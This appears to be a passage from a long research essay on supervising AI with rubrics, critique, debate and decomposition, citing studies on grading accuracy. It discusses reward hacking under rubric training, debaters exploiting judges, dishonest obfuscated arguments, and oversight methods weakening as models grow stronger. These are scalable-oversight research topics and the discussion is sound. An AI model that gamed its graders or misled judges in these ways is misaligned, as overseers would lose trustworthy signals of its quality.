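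Experts were clearly better on nuclear weapons and no better on borders. Errors grew with time on both topics, but about 2.5 times as fast on borders. Kahneman and Klein's point about fractionated expertise, that professionals can be skilled at some tasks in their field and not others, therefore applies to anyone grading a foreign-policy plan.

The sample was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the experts' advantage depends on very few events. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war, so luck affected the verdict on the forecasters even after 25 years.

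Later research showed that people can become better at forecasting. In tournaments funded by the US government from 2011, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) found that giving people brief training in probability, having them work in teams and selecting those with good records each made forecasts of unique geopolitical events more accurate. A developer can therefore train overseers and combine the estimates of those with good records.

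Most questions in those tournaments resolved within about a year, so they are weak evidence about judgement over five or ten years. Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster on the topic where experts had no short-run advantage, which suggests that short-range tests may show where long-range judgement is worth trusting.

### A five-year plan for a hospital

Suppose a model writes a five-year plan for a public hospital where emergency patients wait four hours on average. The plan is to open two walk-in clinics for minor complaints and hire 40 nurses to staff them. The hospital's planning director writes a rubric of five equally weighted criteria.

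| Criterion | What it concerns | When someone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The plan sets a waiting-time target for each year | The document | On reading |
| The plan compares at least two alternatives and explains why it rejects them | The document | On reading |
| The budget adds up and names a source of money | Mostly the document | On reading, though the money may not arrive |
| The hospital can hire 40 nurses at the planned pay | Whether the plan would work | After about a year |
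| The clinics will attract enough patients to shorten emergency waits | Whether the plan would work | Years after the clinics open, and only roughly |

A capable model can meet the first three criteria with almost any plan. On the other two, the judge can only assess whether the argument sounds convincing. If the judge accepts convincing arguments, a well-written plan that is bound to fail can score 100%. If it withholds those marks until there is proof, every well-written plan scores 60%, whether it is good or bad.

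The developer has to wait five years to grade the plan by its outcome, and will have replaced the model several times by then. Suppose the hospital's average wait falls from 240 minutes to 200. If waits at similar hospitals fell to 215 minutes over the same period, the plan probably accounts for about 15 minutes of the 40-minute drop, and some of that may be luck. The director may also have changed half the plan by the third year, which would make the result weaker evidence about the original.

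A simulation would be faster. If 60 of the hospital's 200 daily emergency patients have minor complaints and half of them use the clinics, the emergency department has 30 fewer patients, a drop of 15%. If only a tenth use them, the drop is 3%. The simulation can estimate how much each drop would shorten the wait, but someone has to supply the share of patients who would go to the clinics, which is the main uncertainty in the fifth criterion.

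In grading by foresight, an expert such as an experienced hospital manager scores each step before the agent takes it. The manager might prefer a six-month trial of one clinic to opening two clinics at once, because the trial would show how many patients come. Training would favour such cautious steps. But if the best plan were to close a ward and move its staff, and the manager wrongly expected this to lengthen waits, training would teach the agent to avoid it.

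The director could improve the rubric by turning the fourth criterion into a forecast. The plan would give the probability that the hospital fills all 40 posts within twelve months, and a Brier score would grade that forecast a year later. The manager could make similar forecasts for other hiring hospitals, which would test their foresight without feeding the agent's own results into its approval.

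### Strategies that never get a clear verdict

The hospital will eventually know whether it filled the posts. The main difficulty with questions like this is delay, which a developer can overcome by waiting long enough or using enough old cases.

With other strategies, it never becomes clear whether they worked. If a country keeps nuclear weapons for 50 years and nobody attacks, the weapons may have prevented an attack, or nobody may have wanted to attack. In 1997, Tetlock also asked forecasters how likely nuclear war was over the next 100 years. If there is no war by 2097, a forecast of 10% will score better than one of 40%, but a single century cannot show which was closer to the real risk.

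Some goals are too vague to check. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that historical long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to score. Open Philanthropy also points out that even a precise forecast can become impossible to check, for instance if a government stops collecting the relevant statistics. A hospital that aims to "earn the community's trust" could commit to a survey score instead. Graders could then check whether it met the goal, but the hospital might raise the score without becoming more trusted.

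People may also disagree about what counts as success. If the clinics shorten waits but use money that would have paid for cancer screening, even knowing both outcomes perfectly would not settle whether the hospital chose well. The director can give each outcome a weight in the rubric, but another director could reasonably choose different weights.

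## Does anchoring only move the oversight problem to the writer?

The hospital's planning director did not know whether the walk-in clinics would attract enough patients, and an expert who rated the finished plan without a rubric would not have known either. This suggests a general argument against grounded grading:

1. A judge that follows a rubric rewards only what the rubric contains.
2. A rubric contains only what its writer knows.
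3. On tasks beyond people's competence, the writer lacks the same knowledge as a person who rates the outputs directly.

If all three premises are true, a judge with a rubric cannot reward any quality that a direct rater would have missed, and anchoring only moves the oversight problem from the rater to the writer. A rubric could still help an AI judge, because the argument is only about how a rubric compares with a human rater. Rubrics did help in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, but the knowledge in those rubrics came from existing reference answers.

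### What the judge adds

AI judges seem to follow rubrics closely. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this with reports on the security of 12 invented cloud-computing accounts. They had planted weaknesses in each account, so they knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if it met every criterion.

The judges passed at least 95.8% of the correct reports when a researcher wrote the criteria by hand, but at most 4.2% when Claude Opus 5.5 wrote them. The pass rate was lower mainly because Claude's criteria required things that were not part of the task, such as advice on fixing a weakness. Replacing one Claude judge with another changed the results by only a few points.

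Training follows the rubric too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded answers for containing something. Training raised the share of these criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for criteria that required an answer to be accurate or to avoid something.

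A vague criterion leaves more to the judge, so the judge can reward a report for including something the rubric writer didn't know about. Asgari and colleagues added one more weakness to each account without telling the rubric writers. Grading with the hand-written rubrics caught none of the 12 reports that omitted it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught all 12 when it used other rubrics, which asked whether the report mentioned "every other real weakness in the inventory".

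This worked because the judge had the full inventory and only had to compare it with the report. If a rubric asks whether a research plan avoids every serious flaw, the judge has to find the flaws itself. *No Free Labels* found that judges struggle on questions they cannot answer themselves, which is where the writer most needs help. Such a vague criterion adds nothing to the judge's knowledge and mainly directs its attention. That can help, since Sonnet passed every report that left out a planted weakness when asked only for an overall verdict.

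A judge can also add knowledge by overriding a wrong reference answer, but newer judges may do this less. In *Judging Against the Reference*, when the reference was wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading answers by whether they matched it fell by as much as 48.7 percentage points, while GPT-5's fell by no more than 2.8. The questions were short and factual, so the result may not extend to longer work, but if it does, better judges will grade by the writer's mistakes more consistently.

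### Ends without means

Someone who has just learned the rules of Go can write a program that scores a finished game, since the player who controls more of the board wins. The writer doesn't need to know which moves lead to wins, because a model trained on that score can learn this by playing many games and become far stronger than the writer.

The claim that a rubric contains only what its writer knows is therefore true but misleading. The writer of the Go program needs to know only what a win is. Adding advice about good moves could even do harm, because a top player's rubric for good style in 2016 might well have penalised AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol.

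This only works if someone can check whether the model has reached the goal. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) lists Go among the tasks where a correct result can be established easily and with certainty, and contrasts it with business strategy. If a rubric instead rewarded each Go move that "improves the chance of winning", the goal would be the same, but a judge that played badly could not apply the criterion.

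The writer must also state the whole goal. In the vending-machine simulation, its developers could measure an agent's bank balance exactly, but they also wanted the agent to pay valid refunds. The theorem about omitted attributes shows how optimising only part of what people want can sacrifice the rest. For research directions, the goal is hard even to define. The writer can ask for work that "advances the field", but deciding what would count as an advance takes much of the knowledge that the writer lacks.

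### What extra time buys

The writer can spend much longer on a question than a rater can spend on each answer. Suppose a developer needs grades for 1,000 answers to one question. An expert who takes ten minutes per answer needs about 167 hours, which costs $25,000 at $150 an hour. If the expert instead spends ten hours on a rubric and an AI judge applies it, the expert's time costs $1,500. Running the judge also costs money, but usually far less than the amount saved.

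The saving depends on how many answers the rubric grades.

| Answers graded with one rubric | Expert time per answer with a ten-hour rubric | Expert time per answer with direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 60 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 36 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 10,000 | 3.6 seconds | 10 minutes |

In the training runs by Gunjal and colleagues, the model answered each prompt 16 times per pass, so a rubric that took ten hours to write would make up for that time on the fourth pass through the prompts. But writing such rubrics for all 40,000 of their prompts would take 400,000 hours. A developer with that many prompts has to give writers much less time per rubric or let a model write the rubrics.

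A writer with ten hours can read the relevant studies, ask specialists and try the rubric on sample answers. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the writers read several models' answers and restate what the user wants before they write any criteria. They do this to avoid mistakes such as taking "improve my Spanish" at face value and rewarding lists of beginner's vocabulary.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) adds a test before training. The developers use their rubric for grading rewritten search queries only after checking that it ranks known good rewrites above ordinary ones and that its scores track people's labels of how good the search results were.

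The writer may therefore know things that a hurried rater does not. This undermines the third premise only when the knowledge exists but takes time to find. Even with ten weeks, the doctor of 1960 could not have read studies that appeared around 1980.

The rater has an advantage over the writer because the rater sees the answer before deciding what matters. Mistakes in a rubric also affect more grades. If a rater independently misgrades 10% of 1,000 answers, about 100 grades are wrong, and training averages out much of the error. If a rubric has a 10% chance of getting the decisive criterion wrong, the expected number of wrong grades is also 100, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000. If all 1,000 are wrong, training teaches the model the rubric's mistake.

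However, other people can read the rubric and correct it. Dixit and Hosseini could look for faults in the physicians' criteria because the physicians had written them down. But faults that look minor individually can add up. If an answer must meet ten criteria to pass, and each criterion independently fails 5% of good answers by mistake, only about 60% of good answers (0.95¹⁰) will pass.

To find the criteria responsible, Asgari and colleagues divide the blame for each wrongly failed report equally among the criteria that failed it. If F is the set of those criteria, each gets a share of

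$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{|F|}$$

If only one criterion fails a correct report, it gets a full point of blame. If four do, each gets a quarter of a point. Adding up these shares over many reports shows which criteria contribute most to failing correct reports, but the method requires someone to already know which reports are correct.

### Who checks the rubric

If a rubric can be wrong, someone should check it. The checker needs criteria for good rubrics, and those criteria can also be wrong. *Open Rubric System* (2026) already bases its judging on "meta-rubrics", written principles that people can inspect and edit. Aich and colleagues developed measures of rubric quality and tested them by planting known defects in experts' rubrics. The measures could identify which defect had been planted, but this method can only test for defects that someone already recognises.

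The regress is harmless if each level is easier to judge than the one below it and the levels do not share blind spots. Suppose a share e₀ of rubrics contain a serious error, and a share s contain one that no reviewer can recognise. If each level of review catches a share d of the remaining recognisable errors, the share of faulty rubrics after k levels is

$$e_k = s + (e_0 - s)(1-d)^k$$

With e₀ at 20% and d at 50%, three levels reduce the share to 2.5% if there are no shared blind spots. If s is 5%, they reduce it to 6.9%, and further levels cannot bring it below 5%.

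Wen and colleagues tested whether higher levels of critique are easier to judge. They had 32 graduates answer multiple-choice questions, then write critiques comparing two earlier answers, then compare two of those critiques, and so on. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for first answers to 82.5%, 90.6% and 93.8% at the next three levels.

Some of this gain came from using more people's work. A majority vote among seven independent answers, which takes about as much effort as the third level of critique, scored 85.9%. The rise from 90.6% to 93.8% is only two more correct answers out of 64.

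The pattern was weaker when people judged AI systems on questions that most participants found too hard. Accuracy usually rose for the first two levels of critique. At the third, it fell in three of the four experiments and rose in the other. The drops were only one to three questions each and may be chance, but they give no reason to expect that more levels will keep helping.

AI critics were worse at correcting errors from lower levels. When both inputs to a first-level critique were wrong, Gemma 2 9B still found the right answer 13.6% of the time, but at the third level it did so only 2.7% of the time. Qwen2.5 14B did so in less than 2% of such cases at every level. These are old, small models, and newer ones may be better critics, but the result shows how errors can pass upward through several rounds of checking.

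Asgari and colleagues found a similar problem with rubrics, using much newer models. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review the hand-written rubrics for gaps and ambiguity. After four rounds, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another, largely because Opus added requirements for advice. Opus also deleted the question about "every other real weakness" from other rubrics as vague. Those rubrics then missed most of the omissions that the question had caught.

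Having the model write its own tests did not expose the problem. The model wrote 72 reports and labelled each with the verdict it thought correct, and the judge agreed with at least 71 of the labels in every round. The rubrics still failed 94% of the reports that were actually correct. The model had used the same idea of a good report in both the rubrics and the tests, so the two agreed.

Outside information largely fixed the rubrics. After one revision based on 36 reports marked "pass" or "fail", the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to just over 80%. For the eight accounts that had supplied no labels, the share was 75%. A similar revision, using human labels of whether answers were faithful to their sources, raised the share of faithful answers that passed from 42.9% to 71.4%. One round of self-review then lowered it to 46.4%. All the rubric writers, reviewers and judges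 were Claude models, so a reviewer model from another developer might share fewer of the writer's errors.

The labels ended the regress because someone knew which outputs were good. On a task beyond everyone's competence, nobody can supply such labels unless there is an outcome to observe. People can still check that a rubric is clear and does not count the same fault twice, but these checks do not establish whether its criteria are correct.

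### Automation collapse

*Automation collapse*, a post about using AI systems for safety research, makes a similar argument about testing. It describes three ways to develop a method for building safe AI systems:

- People write the method, and AI systems fill in details.
- AI systems write the method, and people judge it by testing the systems it produces.
- AI systems write the method, and people check the reasoning behind it as well as the test results.

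People who judge an AI-written method by tests still need a good reason to believe the tests would catch an unsafe system, even if testing seems to spare them from understanding the method. According to the post, anyone who has such a reason has in effect designed a safe process themselves, and should examine it as carefully as any method people write. Testing AI-written methods therefore "collapses" into people writing the method.

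A commenter on the post argues that whether people examine a process or its output, they need an argument that what they see is evidence of safety. Similarly, a high score is evidence of quality only if someone has reason to think that answers meeting the criteria are good. The rules of Go provide that reason by defining a win, but finding one for a research plan takes much of the judgement that the rubric was supposed to replace.

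The post accepts that even a collapsed scheme could make progress much faster. Checking the AI systems' reasoning would avoid the collapse, but people would then have to follow unfamiliar arguments and decide in advance what evidence to accept. For example, an AI doing research might construct a situation that makes a model misbehave but would almost never occur in practice. People would need to understand how the AI constructed it to see how little it proved.

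The parallel with rubrics is imperfect because errors in a rubric are often easier to reverse. A developer who discovers a bad rubric can usually retrain the model, but may not be able to correct the mistake of deploying a dangerous model.

### The claim that no fixed rubric fits every task

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites a seemingly decisive argument against rubrics, a proof that every fixed, finite rubric fails completely for some measure of quality. The survey adds that as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric matches true quality approaches zero, however carefully someone designs it.

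The proof comes from Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, and it shows much less than that. Let c₁ to cₙ be the scores that an answer gets on n criteria, and let R be its true quality. A rubric predicts R with a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant β. The theorem states that for any criteria, there exists some R with

$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n,\,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i c_i-\beta\right)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

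Even with the best weights α, the rubric predicts this R no better than giving every answer the average score would. The proof treats criteria as directions in a space of possible qualities. A list of n criteria spans at most n dimensions, and the space has more, so some quality is always at right angles to all the criteria.

Suppose a patient needs one of two drugs, but taking both is dangerous. A rubric has one criterion for recommending drug A and another for recommending drug B. If answers recommend only A, only B, both or neither equally often, then half of the good answers recommend A, and so do half of the bad ones. The same is true of B, so no weighting of the two criteria separates good answers from bad ones. Adding a third criterion, "recommends exactly one of the drugs", separates them.

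The theorem lets someone choose the quality after seeing the rubric, and that quality need not be anything people want. If the quality is chosen first, a rubric with that quality as its only criterion is always perfect. The proof does not show how likely a rubric is to fail, so it does not support the survey's claim about probability. Gupta and colleagues say that their theorems offer insight into how rubrics can fail and do not refute rubrics' performance in complex real-world settings.

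CARMO proposes having a model write new criteria for each prompt, but the theorem applies to that method too. Once the model and its instructions are fixed, the method gives every answer a score, and that score can serve as the single criterion in the theorem, so there will be some quality it fails to predict. To avoid this, the method would have to change in response to the quality people want, which requires information about that quality. Gupta and colleagues only conjecture informally that adaptive criteria escape the theorem.

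The theorem therefore gives a good reason not to use one short list of criteria for every task, but it does not show whether a rubric writer knows enough to choose the right criteria for a particular task.

### What anchoring gains

Even if the relocation argument is partly right, it could support any of three conclusions: anchoring gains nothing, it saves time without adding competence, or it adds competence on tasks where someone can check the final result. The table shows how the objections bear on the first two.

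| Objection | "Anchoring gains nothing" | "Anchoring gains time but not competence" |
|---|---|---|
| The writer has more time per question | Defeated if one rubric grades enough answers | Survives |
| The writer can consult others | Defeated if they know something useful | Defeated only where someone has the missing knowledge |
| Others can inspect the rubric | Defeated if they can recognise its errors | Survives unless they know more than the writer |
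| The judge adds its own knowledge | Defeated if that knowledge is sound | Mostly survives, since the judge has that knowledge without a rubric |
| The writer can state an end without the means | Defeated if someone can check the end | Defeated on the same condition |

The claim that anchoring gains nothing is therefore too strong for almost any task with many answers to grade. But anchoring can also make grading worse, as it did when Yue and colleagues had a small model write its own rubrics, and none of the conclusions accounts for this.

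For most research judgement and long-range strategy, anchoring saves time but doesn't extend what people can judge. Careful writers can collect existing knowledge in a rubric and apply it to thousands of answers, but they cannot include what nobody knows. Anchoring does extend what people can judge in Go, and in mathematics when the formal statement is right, because the check works on answers its writer could never have produced.

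Many tasks fall partly into each category. In the alignment experiments by Chen and colleagues, for example, a program could score the agents' training methods, but people had to choose the benchmarks.

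## Ways to supervise beyond the writer's knowledge

When writers lack the knowledge a task requires, AI models could write or improve the rubric, or help people judge the outputs. Developers could also train a model on tasks that people can grade and rely on it to do equally well on harder ones. Or they could examine how a model produces its work instead of the work itself.

### Models that write the rubric

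Models already write many rubrics because using them is cheap. To supervise beyond a human writer's knowledge, a model would also have to find correct criteria that the writer would miss.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, try to find such criteria with a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD):

1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, then proposes criteria.
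2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For the baby with a fever, "gives safe advice" might become "asks how old the baby is" and "says when to go to hospital".
3. The method discards new criteria that overlap with existing ones. It also discards any criterion that favours a weak model's answer over a strong model's.
4. The splitting and filtering continue until the method has rejected about 15 proposals.
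5. A formula sets the weights so that several criteria measuring nearly the same thing do not dominate the score.

Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on JudgeBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers to a difficult question, so guessing would score 50%. The same model wrote the rubrics and judged the answers.

| Source of the criteria | Accuracy with GPT-4o | Accuracy with Llama 3.1 405B |
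|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Model that sees only the prompt | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Model that also sees sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| RRD | 73.3% | 64.8% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone made both judges worse than guessing. RRD did much better, but it depended on good sample answers. GPT-4o scored 73.3% when it and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the samples, but only 62.3% when it wrote them all. Most of the gain therefore came from another strong model's answers. Such samples would not exist for a task that no model does well.

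Shen and colleagues justify adding criteria with an upper limit on the probability that the rubric prefers the wrong answer. In slightly simplified form, it is

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

Here w contains the weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better answer, and Σ describes how the criteria's errors vary together. Adding criteria lowers the limit if they are informative and their errors are not too closely related.

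The derivation assumes that every criterion favours the better answer more often than not. If 21 independent criteria each do so 60% of the time, a majority vote among them picks the better answer about 83% of the time. If each does so only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 17% of the time, and adding more criteria makes the vote less accurate.

RRD tries to satisfy this assumption by comparing a strong model's answer with a weak one's, which works only if the strong model's answer is better. Suppose the strong model has learned to recommend aspirin for feverish children and the weak one does not mention it. RRD would then discard a criterion that penalizes recommending aspirin.

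*C2* (2026) also filters rubrics, but it uses known preferences. It measures whether a rubric moves a judge towards or away from the preferred answer, then trains a verifier to ignore misleading rubrics. This improved accuracy by up to 6.5 points on one benchmark. Training still requires someone to know which answers are better, although they don't have to explain why.

Contrasting answers can also introduce bias, according to *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026). Its rubric writer instead considers only the instruction, including what the user wants and how an answer might fail, so it doesn't need strong sample answers. Its judge can use tools to check answers. However, a model without special training can do very badly at writing rubrics from the prompt alone, as the JudgeBench results show.

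### Updating the rubric during training

A rubric can become outdated as training changes the model. Suppose a rubric rewards medical answers for naming danger signs, and the model learns to list thirty of them. A rubric writer that compares this answer with a shorter one could add a criterion for naming only the signs that matter. Shen and colleagues cite a method by Rezaei and colleagues (2025) that uses such pairwise comparisons to create new criteria during training.

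Updating rubrics can address faults that the writer did not foresee but would recognise. The updates may still add little, as when Ye and Benton updated rubrics for research plans during training.

*EnGRICH* (2026) starts with people's written critiques. A separate model turns each critique into a rubric, and a rubric generator learns to produce such rubrics without seeing the critiques. The generator then trains further, while the model that checks critiques against its rubrics stays fixed. People contribute their knowledge at the start, so later training can improve how the generator uses that knowledge. But it has no new human judgement to correct a mistake that all the critique writers made.

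### How model-written rubrics compare with human ones

The clearest evidence against relying on models to write rubrics comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). *RubricBench* contains 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences, selected to favour difficult cases, such as those where the worse answer was longer or sounded more confident. Human annotators wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each pair without seeing the answers.

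Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself and with the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Most judges were about 27 percentage points less accurate with rubrics they wrote themselves than with human ones. More computation did not close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini generated 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini 3 Flash was still only about 58% accurate after two rounds of refinement, but it reached 75.4% with just two human criteria per pair.

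The models' rubrics tended to miss requirements that the user left unstated. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, but the model's rewarded correct arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% scored higher than one that asked. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin et al.) reports the same problem.

These results probably differ from RRD's because the rubric writers had different information. In *RubricBench*, the models wrote and refined criteria from the instruction alone, while in RRD they were shown strong answers. Refinement seems to help much more when it brings in new information than when a model only reconsiders what it has already written.

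The size of the gap is not a general estimate. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used human preferences as the standard, which favours rubrics by people who share those preferences, and they chose pairs that tend to mislead AI judges. The models also predate the strongest ones of late 2026. But Asgari and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 still wrote criteria that failed almost all correct reports, so newer models have not eliminated the problem.

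People could judge the tasks in *RubricBench*, and models wrote worse rubrics for them than people did. This result does not show whether people or models would write better rubrics for tasks that people cannot judge.

### Breaking a question into parts

A model can help a person judge instead of replacing the human writer. One approach, decomposition, splits a question that is too hard to judge into easier ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces a version called iterated amplification to Christiano and colleagues (2018). A person splits a hard question, AI assistants answer the parts, and the person combines their answers. A model learns to give the combined answer directly, then serves as an assistant on harder questions.

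Someone who cannot judge a whole research paper might still be able to check whether the experiment had a control group, whether the numbers in the text match the data, and whether another result contradicts the conclusion.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that some parts will still require difficult judgement. For example, someone may have to decide how much an experiment on a model deliberately trained to misbehave reveals about a normal model. Decomposition helps if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

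Combining the answers is also difficult. Most methods assume that the conclusion follows if every part is sound, as in a mathematical proof. A safety assessment combines probabilities instead, so an assumption shared by several parts can make the conclusion overconfident, as with the papers on scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people have less evidence to combine. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, and the first agent would be scored on how well the second did. This would test whether the condensed version preserved the conclusions, but not whether they were right.

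People can also make mistakes when they carry out a check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose these rates are at most 30% and 10% per round. A false claim then passes one round at most 40% of the time, and five independent rounds at most about 1% of the time. But if the same misunderstanding makes 10% of people pass the claim in every round, the claim will survive more than 10% of the time, no matter how many rounds they complete.

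### The 2022 sandwiching experiment

Researchers who want to test whether a model's help improves people's judgement need tasks that the participants find hard but someone else can grade. In the "sandwiching" design, which Cotra proposed in 2021, the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts only grade the results at the end.

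Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early, simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of expert graders. Participants chatted with a model while answering specialised exam questions, or questions about a long story they had only five minutes to study.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
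|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. They learned to ask for specific facts before asking for an answer, to restart the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself, and to request quotations they could find in the story.

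The results come from only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one exceptionally strong participant from each group. They also revealed the right answer after every question, so participants could find out which strategies worked. Someone supervising a model on a problem with no known answer would not get this feedback.

Help from the model also made people overconfident. When participants' combined confidence in an exam answer reached the maximum of 99%, they were right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that teams of people and AI systems did worse when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem.

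### Critique and debate

A person may overlook a flaw but recognise it when someone points it out. In critique, one AI system looks for faults in another's answer, and a judge decides whether the objections are valid. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems defend opposing answers. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the judge only has to follow the argument.

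A single adviser gives much weaker protection. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers, even though the advisers defended the wrong answer half the time. The judges therefore became less accurate as the advisers improved.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people in five experiments. The topics were unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the topic.

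Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but fell slightly with a single adviser, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate clearly changed people's minds in the right direction, but with roughly a hundred people per experiment, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. If a developer used the verdicts after debate as rewards, about 42% of them would favour the false statement.

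When Carro and colleagues combined and weighted several people's votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier, because in panels of similar AI judges, a judge who alone had the right answer switched more often than one who alone had the wrong answer. Diverse panels showed the reverse pattern.

Debate had mixed effects on single AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. None of the group methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even with up to seven judges. Carro and colleagues also introduced panels in which people and models deliberate together. The results for AI groups suggest that the models on such a panel could add votes but little independent judgement.

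### When critique helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when criticism improves a weaker AI judge's verdicts. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or visual puzzle and defended it. Another copy said whether it agreed and why. The judge saw the problem, the answer and both copies' arguments. For comparison, it also judged answers with only the proposer's defence.

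Debate helped in three of five pairs of models, where it raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. In one pair, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5%.

Two conditions distinguished the pairs that benefited:

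- The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
- The judge checked the critic's objections instead of just weighing them as testimony.

One good critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A developer can therefore reduce costs by using a single critique per answer instead of a full debate. However, five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and all the problems had answers that a program could check.

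Elasky and colleagues also used programs to determine whether the critic was better than the judge. A developer may have no way to determine this for research judgement or strategy. Elasky and colleagues also cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who tested several oversight methods in games and found that all of them became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

Developers can also train models through debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds that this reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. But the evidence comes from mathematics, where the judge can compare a final answer with its own calculation. The paper warns that persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder to detect when there is no objective answer. Wells and colleagues (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, found that debaters learned to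 exploit the judge even in mathematics.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate depends on an honest debater being able to point to the mistake in a dishonest argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses cases where the honest debater can't. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many difficult claims, at least one of which is false. Its opponent may know that the argument contains an error but be unable to find it. Barnes described this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after it arose naturally in debate experiments.

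Suppose a dishonest debater makes a 100-step argument in which each step looks sound. The opponent cannot identify the false step, so a judge who asks for it will side with the dishonest debater.

Prover-estimator debate shifts the burden of finding a flaw to the prover. The prover breaks its argument into claims, and the estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover wins only by showing that these probabilities are wrong, so if neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

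In the example, the estimator might give each step a 99% probability of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only about 37%. That is enough to show that the argument does not establish its conclusion, even if the estimator has not identified the false step.

This protection also excludes some correct arguments, because they too depend on very precise probabilities. If each of the 100 steps were 99.9% certain, the conclusion would be about 90% likely, but a prover with a correct argument might be unable to show that 99.9% is right and 99% is wrong. The method could therefore reject good research that relies on many small steps. Its protection against obfuscation is a theoretical result and depends on the behavior of capable debaters when they play the game well.

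### Training on tasks that people can grade

A developer can also grade only the tasks that the writer understands and hope that what the model learns carries over to other tasks. In easy-to-hard generalisation, the model trains on easy problems with reliable grades and then attempts harder ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, it trains on a weaker supervisor's imperfect grades and, ideally, outperforms the supervisor.

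Weak-to-strong training can work because the stronger model may already have the relevant ability. Suppose a teacher occasionally makes mistakes when marking sums. A student who already understands arithmetic might still learn that the task is to add correctly. But if the teacher always makes the same mistake with negative numbers, the student may learn that mistake as part of the task.

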